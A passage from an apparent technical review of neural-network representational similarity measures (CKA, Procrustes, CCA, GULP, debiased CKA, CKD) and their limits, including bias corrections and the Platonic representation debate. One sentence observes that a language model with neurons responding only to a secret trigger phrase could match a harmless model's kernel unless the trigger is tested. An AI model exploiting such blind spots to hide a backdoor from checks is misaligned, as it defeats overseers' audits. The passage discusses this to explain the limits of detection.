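Git Re-Basin, by Ainsworth and colleagues, finds the permutation from the weights alone. For a network with one hidden layer, it multiplies the matching incoming and outgoing weights of each pair of neurons, adds up the products, and looks for the pairing with the highest total. In the example, the existing order scores 0 and the swap scores 1 + 4 + 9 + 1 = 15. In deeper networks, reordering one layer also reorders the incoming weights of the next, so the method solves an assignment problem for one layer at a time and repeats until nothing changes. It aligned two separately trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 well enough that moving in a straight line between their weights didn't raise the loss. This worked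 less well for narrower networks.

Li and Shen have since extended merging to transformers with billions of parameters, which need other maps as well as permutations. Merging still requires the map at each point, which neither a kernel nor a CKA score contains.

### Drift and superposition

Supporters of kernels can reply that single neurons are often less stable than the computation they contribute to. If representational drift leaves the kernel nearly constant, comparing the same brain neuron by neuron on two days would show a large change that makes no difference to the animal. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues add that if neurons are roughly interchangeable, experimenters don't need to follow the same cells from day to day, because any large enough sample gives nearly the same kernel.

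That argument works only if drift amounts to a rotation, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that it may not. They consider four ReLU neurons that respond to directions on a circle and have preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. Turning all four preferred directions by the same angle φ makes no difference to any task that treats all directions alike, because a later layer can turn its weights to match.

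However, the turn does change the kernel. For inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, neighbouring inputs have an inner product of sin φ cos φ. When φ is 0, each input activates one neuron and the inner product is 0. At 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons and the inner product is 0.5. CKA between these two versions is 0.82, and the best one-to-one pairing of neurons has an average correlation of 0.58, so the versions are not equivalent under either measure. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also find that training with random noise, or with a penalty on activity, can make such codes drift, and that their kernels change as they do. Kernels should therefore be unaffected by only some kinds of drift.

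Superposition challenges neuron matching more directly, because each neuron helps represent several features and two networks may distribute the same features across their neurons differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate the effect on the score in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. If each neuron in one network responds to one feature, and each neuron in the other mixes n independent features equally, the best correlation is 1/√n. When n is 3, this is 0.58, even though both networks represent the same features.

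Longon and colleagues confirmed the problem in pairs of small networks trained to reproduce 64 features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. For almost every neuron, the best match in the other network scored below 0.5 for similarity in the features the two neurons mixed. The researchers then matched features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. The soft-matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but fell for those with 8, perhaps because the two networks had stored different features.

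In classifiers trained on ImageNet, Longon and colleagues found that the change raised the score at both layers they tested in a vision transformer and at a late layer of ResNet50, but lowered it at an intermediate layer of ResNet50. They suggest that the intermediate layer's features are simple enough for neurons to represent separately, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits. Autoencoders can also create new features rather than recover existing ones, which makes the improvements harder to interpret.

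Superposition is a good reason not to treat neurons as the only possible units, but it doesn't justify ignoring all rotations. The features still lie along particular directions, which a kernel doesn't show. Two networks that spread the same features across their neurons differently can have different kernels, because the kernel depends on how much the features' directions overlap. Longon and colleagues match features, rather than neurons, one-to-one.

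## Whether similar kernels mean similar computation

People who compare hidden layers usually do so to learn about what the networks compute. A layer's kernel is linked to computation because it determines what a linear decoder can read from the layer. But this link is limited to what later layers could read, on average over many tasks, for the inputs tested. Researchers have found many cases in which the kernel changes but the behaviour does not, or the reverse.

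### Kernels as averages over decoding tasks

Suppose we want to read some quantity from a hidden layer, such as the brightness of each image. Let z be the vector of its values for the M inputs, and let X hold the layer's centred activations. A linear decoder with weights w predicts Xw. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, choose the weights that make this prediction agree with z as strongly as possible, with a penalty for large weights. Leaving out constants, they maximise

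zᵀXw − ½‖w‖².

Setting the gradient, Xᵀz − w, to zero gives the best weights, w = Xᵀz, so the decoded signal is XXᵀz = K_X z. For a second layer, the decoded signal is K_Y z, and the inner product of the two signals is zᵀK_X K_Y z.

Suppose the target z is random, with uncorrelated values of mean 0 and variance 1, so that the average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix. The average inner product is then tr(K_X K_Y), the numerator of CKA. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the same averages for each layer with itself gives CKA. CKA is therefore the average agreement between the two layers' decoded signals over random targets, normalised by each layer's average agreement with itself.

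If we penalise the size of the decoded signal instead of the weights, the score for layers of equal width becomes the mean squared correlation of CCA. The choice between CKA and CCA therefore depends partly on whether large decoding weights should be penalised.

The three-input example shows how the average works. The target (1, −1, 0) separates input 1 from input 2, and the signals decoded for it from the original layer and from its tripled copy have a cosine of 0.91. For the target (1, 1, −2), which separates input 3 from the other two, the cosine is only 0.59. Once we scale the two targets to the same length, the first supplies 90 per cent of CKA's numerator because both layers decode it more strongly, so CKA, at 0.85, is much closer to 0.91 than to 0.59.

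Two layers can also be similar on average but differ on the one task that matters. Suppose a layer represents medical scans along 100 uncorrelated directions of equal variance, one of which indicates a tumour. A second layer is identical but lacks that direction. CKA between them is 99/√(100 × 99), or about 0.995, yet a linear decoder can detect the tumour only from the first layer.

Random targets also differ from most real tasks because they give unrelated values to nearly identical photographs. If researchers know which tasks matter, they can average zzᵀ over those tasks to get K_z, and the formula becomes tr(K_X K_z K_Y). Harvey and colleagues also show how to find the tasks on which two layers agree most and least. For targets of length 1, the highest and lowest agreement are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X). In the three-input example, the highest is 5.48.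 The lowest is 0, which occurs when the target has the same value for every input. Among targets with mean zero, the lowest is 0.07.

The Procrustes distance is stricter than an average over tasks. Harvey and colleagues prove that if it is small, the average squared difference between decoded signals must be small too, but the converse can fail when the kernels differ in many dimensions. For example, suppose two layers have nothing in common, and each spreads a total variance of 1 evenly over n directions. Their squared Procrustes distance is 2, the largest possible value, whatever n is. The average squared difference between decoded signals is 2/n, which is only 0.02 when n is 100, because each layer decodes any one random target weakly. (CKA is 0 here, since it divides by the strength of the decoded signals.)

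### A bound for every task

In *GULP*, Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) avoid relying on an average by looking for the task on which two layers differ most. For a given target, they fit a linear regression with a ridge penalty of strength λ to predict the target from each layer, then take the root-mean-square difference between the two predictions. GULP is the largest such difference over all targets with a mean square of at most 1. Without this limit, scaling up the target could make the difference arbitrarily large.

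The predictions are A_X z and A_Y z, where A_X = X(XᵀX/M + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ/M and A_Y has the same form. Boix-Adserà and colleagues compute the distance as the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A_X − A_Y. This is in general an upper bound on the largest difference between the predictions, although they present it as equal. The largest difference is the largest singular value of A_X − A_Y, whereas the formula combines all the singular values. A small distance therefore guarantees that the predictions are close for every permitted target, but a large distance might come from one big difference or from many small ones.

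GULP does detect the missing tumour. If we scale each layer's total variance to 1 and set λ to 0.01, the first layer's decoder recovers the tumour signal at half its size, and the second layer's decoder recovers none of it. The GULP distance between the layers is then 0.50, almost all of it from the task of decoding the tumour signal.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested GULP on 37 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They gave 5,000 images random numerical labels, fitted ridge regressions to each network's representations, and compared the predictions on new images. For each ridge penalty they tried, GULP with the same penalty tracked the differences in predictions better than the other distances did. But in preliminary experiments with logistic regression, which predicts classes, GULP did not predict how well the fitted regressions would generalise. This limits its use, because classifiers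 and language models usually end in a logistic layer.

### Changing the kernel but not the behaviour

A later layer doesn't have to use everything in a hidden layer. Suppose two neurons respond to four inputs with (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). We add a third neuron whose activation is c for the first and last inputs and 0 for the other two, and we set its outgoing weights to zero. The network's output doesn't change, but CKA between the old layer and the new one is √32/√(32 + c⁴), which is 0.82 when c is 2 and 0.06 when c is 10. CCA would be 1, because the new layer still contains both original neurons.

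Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analyse this kind of change in general. They copy a layer's responses and move some of them a distance c in one direction. The squared distances between moved and unmoved responses grow like c², so for large c a single pattern dominates the copy's centred kernel: positive within each group and negative between the groups. CKA then measures only how much of this pattern the original kernel contains. As c grows, it approaches

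(ρ/(1 − ρ)) × (‖m‖²/v) × √d.

Here ρ is the fraction of responses left in place, m is their mean, v is the average squared length of a centred response, and d is the effective number of dimensions.

The formula also covers a single outlier, because moving one response in one direction is the same, after centring, as moving all the others in the opposite direction. With 10,000 inputs, 100 effective dimensions and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the mean, the similarity approaches about 0.001 as the outlier moves farther away. Moving the response to one input far enough can therefore make two otherwise identical layers look unrelated. The movement has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to it.

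Davari and colleagues confirmed this on a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved part of the last hidden layer's responses in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA with the original responses fell to nearly 0, even though the same linear classifier labelled more than 90 per cent of both versions correctly. Gaussian CKA can fail in the same way. On artificial data, it dropped below 0.2 at the larger bandwidths but was unaffected at a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance.

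They also trained networks to keep their original outputs while producing a chosen map of CKA between layers. The table gives the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after this training.

| Target for the CKA map | Accuracy with linear CKA | Accuracy with Gaussian CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% | 85.5% |
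| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers as different as possible | 85.4% | 84.3% |

The researchers could make the similarity maps resemble pictures of a carrot or a sword, with accuracy between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent. In wide ResNets, they removed the block structure, so that the maps looked like those of a narrower network, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. In the network trained to have similar layers throughout, part of one class had moved far away from everything else. This is the mechanism in their theorem, although the training procedure did not specify it.

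These results show that a CKA map does not follow from a network's accuracy, or even approximately from its outputs. They don't show that ordinary training often produces such large shifts, and Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter them. The risk is greater when nobody knows how a model was trained, or when someone has a reason to change the score. (Such changes may be harder to make in language models, as Zhang and colleagues' failed attempt to disguise a copied one suggests.)

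Layers can also get a high score when their features differ. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct labels, one trained on random labels, and an untrained one. CKA between the early layers was fairly high, but their filters looked very different, and their features were not equally useful to linear classifiers trained on them.

### Which measures notice a loss of accuracy?

A useful measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and not to changes that don't. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) call these properties sensitivity and specificity in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, where they test CKA, the Procrustes distance and PWCCA, the version of CCA that performed best for them.

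The specificity test compared BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Under PWCCA, the seventh layers of two models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. CKA did much better, rating layer 7 of another model as more similar than layer 4 or 10 of the same model. The Procrustes distance did this only when the layers within the same model were four or five apart.

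One test of sensitivity was to delete the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest. A change counted as detectable once the altered layer was further from the original than the same layer typically is in a model with a different random seed. Linear classifiers, called probes, were trained on the remaining components to tell positive from negative film reviews. Probe accuracy was 80 per cent before any deletion, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

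| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA therefore did not detect the loss of all but about 23 of the layer's 768 dimensions, even though most of the useful information about sentiment was gone. This happened because CKA gives high-variance directions so much weight. The same weighting usefully makes CKA less sensitive to differences between random seeds, which lie mostly in low-variance directions.

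Ding and colleagues then ran a broader test. In each collection of models or layers, they took the most accurate one as a reference and measured how well a layer's distance from it predicted the difference in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for language models, where 1 means that ranking by distance and ranking by difference in accuracy give the same order.

| What varies | Accuracy on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
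|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed | Matching questions to answers (probe) | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| Layer and seed | Film reviews (probe) | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and seed | Film reviews (probe) | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
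| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

The Procrustes distance always performed nearly as well as the best measure, so it is a good default when the kind of change is unknown. It is also a function of the two kernels, so CKA's weak result on deleted components comes from how CKA compares kernels rather than from the use of kernels.

The last three rows concern behaviour on inputs unlike those used to compare the layers. The fine-tuned models performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on sentences with misleading word overlap ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. All three measures gave some indication of these differences when computed only on ordinary sentences, but almost no indication of differences in numerical reasoning. In image classifiers, the correlation with accuracy on corrupted images was also low, at 0.041 for CKA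 and 0.060 for Procrustes.

### When the function determines the kernel

The networks of Davari and colleagues kept their behaviour only approximately, but in two-layer linear networks we can say exactly when the kernel can change without changing the function. The hidden layer can stretch its responses if the output weights undo the stretching, and it can carry information that the task doesn't need if the output weights cancel it. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's hidden responses in the shape of an elephant while it still solved its task perfectly. The task was to place items in a hierarchy, and the kernel showed no trace of that hierarchy.

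In a further experiment, networks moved at random among the weights that solve a task. RSA scores between unconstrained networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Linear regression between layers was no more reliable, so the problem isn't limited to kernels. Its score depended more on how the weights were constrained than on whether the functions matched.

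Choosing the solution with the smallest weights makes the kernel unique. Braun and colleagues show that robustness to noise can also make it unique, but only if the noise is in the weights. The network with one hidden neuron computes the same function whether its incoming and outgoing weights are 2 and 2 or 6 and 2/3, because only their product matters. Noise of variance σ² in the input therefore causes an expected squared error of 16σ² in both cases. If we instead add independent noise of variance σ² to each weight, the expected squared error for an input of 1 is about 8σ² with the first pair of weights and 36σ² with the second.

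In general, noise in the weights adds an error that grows with the size of the hidden activations and the outgoing weights, and minimising these together fixes the kernel. Good performance on new data doesn't restrict the kernel, because it depends only on the product W₂W₁. Minimising the weights generally gives a different kernel from minimising the activations and outgoing weights together, so RSA can give an imperfect score to two networks that compute the same function but are optimal under different criteria.

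Nonlinear networks have similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its hidden responses to 1,024 images until they formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label. Braun and colleagues also made changes that preserve the function exactly, such as adding neurons with no outgoing weights, or duplicating neurons and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Networks with extra or rescaled neurons lost accuracy faster when noise affected the weights, as the linear theory suggests. Duplicated neurons did less harm because their noise partly averaged out.

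Duplicating neurons can be enough to make two networks' kernels almost completely dissimilar, even if the networks compute the same function. Suppose a layer has two neurons, a and b, with uncorrelated responses of equal variance. One network has n copies of a and one of b, and another has one copy of a and n of b. If the copies of each neuron split its original outgoing weights, both networks compute the same function, but the CKA between them is 2n/(n² + 1), which is 0.20 for 10 copies and 0.02 for 100. Yamins and Nayebi prove that duplication can reduce CKA to zero, and that CKA returns to 1 for linearly aligned networks once one removes the redundant neurons and fixes the scales of the rest.

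Whether kernels reveal function in practice therefore depends on how strongly training discourages such redundancy. Starting from small weights and penalising large ones both discourage it, which may be why separately trained networks so often have similar kernels. This effect comes from training, so one would have to check it for each kind of network.

### No measure wins every test

*ReSi*, the broadest test of these measures, compares 24 of them on 14 architectures and seven datasets, covering images, language and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two of its six tests check whether differences between representations track differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can group models by how they were trained: on true or random labels, with or without an artificial shortcut that reveals the answer, and on inputs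 altered to different degrees. The last checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

The table gives results for one language model (BERT on film reviews) and one image classifier (ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet classes). Each cell gives BERT's score and then ResNet18's. Higher is better, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | One-to-one matching of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
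| Differences in accuracy | −0.06, 0.36 | −0.14, 0.21 | −0.33, −0.02 | −0.33, 0.21 |
| Differences in predictions | 0.48, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.24 | −0.32, 0.13 | −0.01, 0.28 |
| Random labels | 0.59, 1.00 | 0.49, 0.72 | 0.27, 0.81 | 0.44, 0.72 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38, 1.00 | 0.43, 1.00 | 0.32, 0.99 | 0.36, 0.97 |
| Altered inputs | 0.61, 0.90 | 0.52, 0.71 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.34, 0.46 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96, 0.87 | 0.99, 0.55 | 1.00, 0.11 | 0.99, 0.01 |

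In these examples, CKA mostly does better than the other measures, which is encouraging for kernels. But even CKA predicts differences in accuracy poorly, and it doesn't reliably identify which BERT models learned to use a shortcut. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was the Jaccard overlap between each input's nearest neighbours in the two layers. Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half.

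Apart from the test of layer distance, *ReSi* uses only the last hidden layer, so its results may not hold for earlier layers. Its tests also rely on the assumption that models compute alike if and only if they were trained alike, which is plausible but not certain. The results are therefore better evidence about which measures detect known differences in training than about which detect shared computation.

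### What one can infer in each direction

Networks that compute the same function can have different kernels, as the unused neurons, duplicates and elephants show. This can also happen when nobody has deliberately altered a network. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) compares networks that predict the properties of materials from the positions of their atoms. Two with similar designs had a CKA above 0.8 at their final layers. A transformer scored below 0.4 with every network of the other design, although the study describes the information that can be read from their representations as similar. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that two networks do different things.

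If two layers have the same kernel on M inputs, any linear readout of those inputs from one layer is also available from the other, with weights of the same norm. This is because Y = XQ for some rotation or reflection Q, so the weights Qᵀw applied to the second layer give the same output as w applied to the first.

But the networks may use different readouts. In the three-input example, two networks with the same hidden layer, and therefore the same kernel, give different outputs when their outgoing weights differ. Weights of (1, 0) give the outputs 1, 0 and 1, while weights of (0, 1) give 0, 1 and 1.

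Two networks with matching kernels may still behave differently on inputs that were not tested. Suppose each network has a hidden neuron that computes ReLU(x), but one has a second neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1). The second neuron outputs zero for every input up to 1, so if researchers test only inputs between 0 and 1, the kernels match exactly (before dividing by width). At x = 2, the second neuron is active and can change the network's output. Similarly, a language model with neurons that respond only to a secret trigger phrase could have the same kernel as a harmless model, unless the phrase is among the inputs tested. Testing more inputs makes this less likely, but no finite sample rules it out.

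### Claims that need interventions

Comparing the kernels of two layers is enough to support the claim that they arrange the tested inputs similarly. Training a decoder and testing it on new inputs can support the claim that a layer contains some information. But neither method shows that the network uses the information. Showing that requires changing the activations or weights and observing the effect on the output.

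In the four-input example with c = 10, the third neuron accounts for nearly all of the kernel, but setting it to zero doesn't change the output. Setting either of the other two to zero would change any output that relies on that neuron. We can't learn this by comparing kernels, because they don't include the outgoing weights. Nor can comparing kernels establish that two networks use the same circuit, that a direction causes a behaviour, or that one layer could replace another. Stitching is one way to test the last of these claims.

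*When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) compares versions of a model that learned from different artificial databases, using about 20,000 activations for each comparison. Two of the versions had similar weights, yet one of them had the most unusual late layers of any version, as measured by CKA. The paper concludes that similar weights don't imply similar computation, and it relies on interventions to judge the importance of individual components. The interventions are essential because CKA shows only that the late layers arrange the same inputs differently, and two versions could differ in that way and still use the relations in a database identically.

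## How well a kernel comparison can be estimated

Researchers compute similarity scores from a limited number of inputs, and neuroscientists can record only a small sample of a brain's neurons. Either limit can bias a score, making it wrong on average, not just noisy. This bias is large in CKA, and it has affected the evidence for a prominent claim that capable models are coming to represent the world in the same way.

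### Why unrelated layers can look alike

Suppose two layers of N neurons respond to M inputs with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1, so the layers have nothing in common. Each diagonal entry of a layer's kernel XXᵀ compares an input with itself and is a sum of N squares, so it is about N. Each off-diagonal entry compares two different inputs. Its positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so its typical size is √N.

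The numerator of CKA sums the products of matching entries in the two kernels. The off-diagonal products are as often negative as positive, so they largely cancel, leaving the M diagonal products, which are each about N² and add up to about MN². The squared entries of each kernel add up to about MN² on the diagonal and M²N off it. CKA is therefore about MN²/(MN² + M²N) = N/(N + M), with or without centring.

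The table gives the approximate CKA between two such unrelated layers.

| | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 neurons | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 neurons | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

For 8,192 neurons and 200 inputs, the formula gives 0.976, the score Tang and colleagues got for two random matrices of that size.

CKA computed from a limited number of inputs is also too high for layers that are partly alike. Suppose each layer has N neurons and spreads its variance evenly, and the score would be c with unlimited inputs. With M inputs, the score is about (N + cM)/(N + M). A true value of 0.25 therefore becomes about 0.625 when there are as many inputs as neurons.

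Trained layers usually concentrate their variance in fewer directions than they have neurons, which lowers the score that unrelated layers get by chance. That score then depends on the effective number of dimensions, which is the square of the sum of the principal components' variances, divided by the sum of the squared variances. Two unrelated layers with 8,192 neurons but 50 effective dimensions would score about 50/(50 + 200) = 0.2 on 200 inputs.

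### Correcting for sampled inputs

Since the bias comes from comparing each input with itself, the obvious remedy is to set the diagonals of both kernels to zero. Ordinary centring would partly undo this, because the averages it subtracts mix the entries again. Song and colleagues derived a formula in 2012 that centres the kernels without bringing the self-comparisons back. If K and H are the two kernels with zeros on their diagonals, and 1 is a column of ones, the corrected numerator is

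S(K, H) = [tr(KH) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀH1)/((M − 1)(M − 2)) − 2(1ᵀKH1)/(M − 2)] / (M(M − 3)).

This estimate equals the true value on average over random draws of the inputs. It needs at least four inputs, so we can't apply it to the three-input example. Debiased CKA uses the same formula for the numerator and for both terms in the denominator. It can be slightly negative. It also still has a small bias, because a ratio of unbiased estimates isn't itself unbiased.

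The correction makes a large difference for brain data, where recordings often have far more measurements than inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared two image classifiers with brain responses to the same pictures. As a control, they shuffled the brain responses so they no longer matched the pictures. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct order than for the shuffled one with fMRI scans, and no higher with MEG, which measures magnetic fields outside the head. Debiased CKA was about zero for all the shuffled data and slightly positive for the fMRI responses in their correct order. Without the shuffled control, someone could easily have taken the ordinary scores as evidence that the classifiers resembled the brain.

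### Correcting for sampled neurons

Recording too few neurons makes CKA too low. We can write CKA's numerator as a sum of squared covariances between neurons in one system and neurons in the other. The denominator contains a similar sum for each system, which includes the covariance of every neuron with itself. These self-comparisons make the denominator too large.

The same distortion appears in the kernel's eigenvalues. Suppose a kernel for 1,000 inputs has 1,000 eigenvalues equal to 1 when computed from unlimited neurons. A kernel from 100 neurons has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, and because the total stays about the same, these average 10. A second sample of 100 neurons from the same population has its non-zero eigenvalues in different directions, so the two samples look dissimilar.

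Chun and colleagues (2025) and Kang and colleagues (2025) analysed the effects of sampling neurons. Xiong and colleagues rederive one of Chun's results for neurons with Gaussian responses:

observed CKA ≈ true CKA / √((1 + D_X/N_X)(1 + D_Y/N_Y)).

Here N_X and N_Y are the numbers of recorded neurons, and D_X and D_Y are the effective numbers of dimensions of the kernels that unlimited neurons would give. If the two populations are identical and have 50 effective dimensions, CKA should be 1, but recording 100 neurons from each gives about 0.67, and recording 10 gives about 0.17. Chun and colleagues correct for this by leaving out every term that pairs a neuron with itself. They also apply Song's correction for inputs.

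Whether to apply the correction for neurons depends on whether we want to compare these particular neurons or the populations they were sampled from. The two random layers from before score about N/(N + M). This score falls toward 0 as we add inputs and keep the same neurons, because these neurons are unrelated, but it rises toward 1 as we add neurons and keep the same inputs, because both populations treat all the inputs as equally different from one another. A score of 0.5 therefore overestimates the similarity of these neurons and underestimates that of their populations. The correction for inputs is usually enough for an artificial layer with every neuron recorded, but brain recordings generally need both corrections.

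### A distance without bias

Xiong and colleagues prove that no correction can completely remove the bias from CKA or from the squared Procrustes distance. Suppose every neuron in one system has tuning curve a. In another system, each neuron has tuning curve a with probability p and tuning curve b otherwise, where a and b are uncorrelated and both have mean 0 and variance 1. With unlimited data, the three measures are

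- CKA: p/√(2p² − 2p + 1)
- squared Procrustes distance: 2 − 2√p
- squared CKD: 2(1 − p)².

If we record N neurons from the second system, the only information about p is how many of them have tuning curve a. The probability of each count is a polynomial in p, so the average of any estimate is also a polynomial in p. The formulas for CKA and the squared Procrustes distance are not polynomials, so no estimate of either can be right on average for every p. Squared CKD, the squared distance between the two centred kernels, is a polynomial, so this argument doesn't rule out such an estimate for it.

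To estimate the squared distance between two systems' kernels without bias, we add the terms that compare each system with itself and subtract twice the term that compares the systems with each other. We correct the first two terms for both inputs and neurons, but the last only for inputs, because it never pairs a neuron with itself.

An unbiased estimate could still be too noisy to use, so Xiong and colleagues also bound its variance. With M inputs and N_X and N_Y neurons, let ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y. Then

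variance < C(CKD² · ε + ε²).

The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution and that each system's neurons are independent draws from a population of tuning curves. It also assumes that the responses have finite fourth moments, and C depends on the largest of them. Electrodes pick up neighbouring cells, so the neurons in a brain recording are only roughly independent draws.

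If two systems differ, reducing ε by a factor of 100 reduces the typical error by about a factor of 10. If they are identical, the first term is zero and the error falls by a factor of 100.

The number of input dimensions does not appear in ε. It could enter through C, but not if the neurons' responses have a fixed upper limit, as firing rates do. This is unusual for statistics with complex inputs. For example, at the standard rate for curves with one degree of smoothness, halving the error in estimating a single tuning curve takes 64 times as many inputs in ten dimensions and 2⁵¹ times as many in 100. CKD is easier to estimate because it requires only averages over pairs of inputs, not the responses to every input in between.

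The bound also shows how to balance the number of inputs against the number of neurons. With 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons from each system, ε is 0.021. Using 10,000 inputs lowers it only to 0.0201, while recording 200 neurons from each system lowers it to 0.011. Xiong and colleagues advise keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons about equal, unless one is much harder to obtain than the other. This advice is less relevant to someone who has recorded a whole artificial layer and wants to know only about that layer, because more inputs will then keep reducing the error.

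The experiments mostly agree with the theory. In random ReLU networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 input dimensions, the variance fell at least as fast as the bound requires. It followed the same pattern in small convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and in recordings from three visual areas of two macaques. When Xiong and colleagues compared four networks and six brain recordings at once, balanced samples ranked the distances about as well as, or better than, samples with many more inputs or neurons. CKA's variance followed no such regular pattern, and samples recovered the CKA ranking less accurately than the CKD ranking, especially when the samples were small.

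Xiong and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible C, so the bound shows how the error shrinks but doesn't give useful error bars. For error bars, they recommend resampling inputs and neurons together. When CKD is close to zero, they recommend a permutation test instead, because resampling is unreliable there. Noise that neurons share within a trial causes another bias, which adding inputs or neurons cannot remove. Showing each input twice and multiplying only responses from different trials removes it.

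### Are capable models converging?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from images. To test this, Huh's team gave language models 1,024 captions from Wikipedia and gave vision models the matching pictures.

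This measure compares a vision model with a language model by their nearest neighbours. For each picture, it finds the ten other pictures with the most similar responses in the vision model. For the matching caption, it finds the ten other captions with the most similar responses in the language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the pairs. As with CKA, rotations don't change the score. Neither does any change to the distances that keeps their order, so two models can score 1 even if their kernels differ.

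Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores, which Huh and colleagues took as evidence of convergence, but the scores were low. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured 0.135 for one pair of models, so on average about 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with 0.1 neighbours expected by chance. They also point out that Huh and colleagues found only a "weak trend of alignment between models" with CKA.

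*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that model size inflates the scores in such comparisons in two ways. Larger models are wider, and the models in this test had between 0.19 and 8 times as many neurons per layer as there were inputs, so the CKA score expected by chance varied greatly. Larger models also have more layers, and Huh and colleagues reported the highest score over all pairs of layers, which tends to rise by chance as the number of pairs grows.

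To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, compute the score for every pair of layers, and keep the highest. They repeat this several hundred times and set a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the observed score, or zero if s is below τ. For example, if s is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2.

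They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability. (The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of pairs.)

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| CKA corrected for sampled inputs | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
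| Shared neighbours, nearest 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, nearest 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend mostly disappeared for measures of overall geometry but remained for measures of which inputs are neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with video models.

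All 204 pairs of vision and language models scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, so their results don't show that the two have unrelated geometries. Calibration did weaken the evidence that global agreement between them increases with capability.

Shi, Han and colleagues reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the calibration can itself remove a real trend. The highest shuffled score tends to come from layers with many effective dimensions, which may not be the layers with the highest real score. Suppose a small model has one layer, with a real score of 0.5 and a chance level of 0.1, so its calibrated score is 0.44. A larger model has the same layer and a second one with a real score of 0.45 and a chance level of 0.4. Its highest real score is still 0.5, but the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so the calibrated score falls to 0.17 even though the larger model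 has lost none of the smaller one's agreement.

Something like this seems to happen in practice. In one family of language models, calibration changed the CKA trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from each model's features separately. When they used a fixed middle or final layer instead of the best layer, the trend kept its sign after calibration. This is a good reason to treat global convergence as an open question, but it doesn't validate the original CKA trend, because width still inflates the uncorrected scores.

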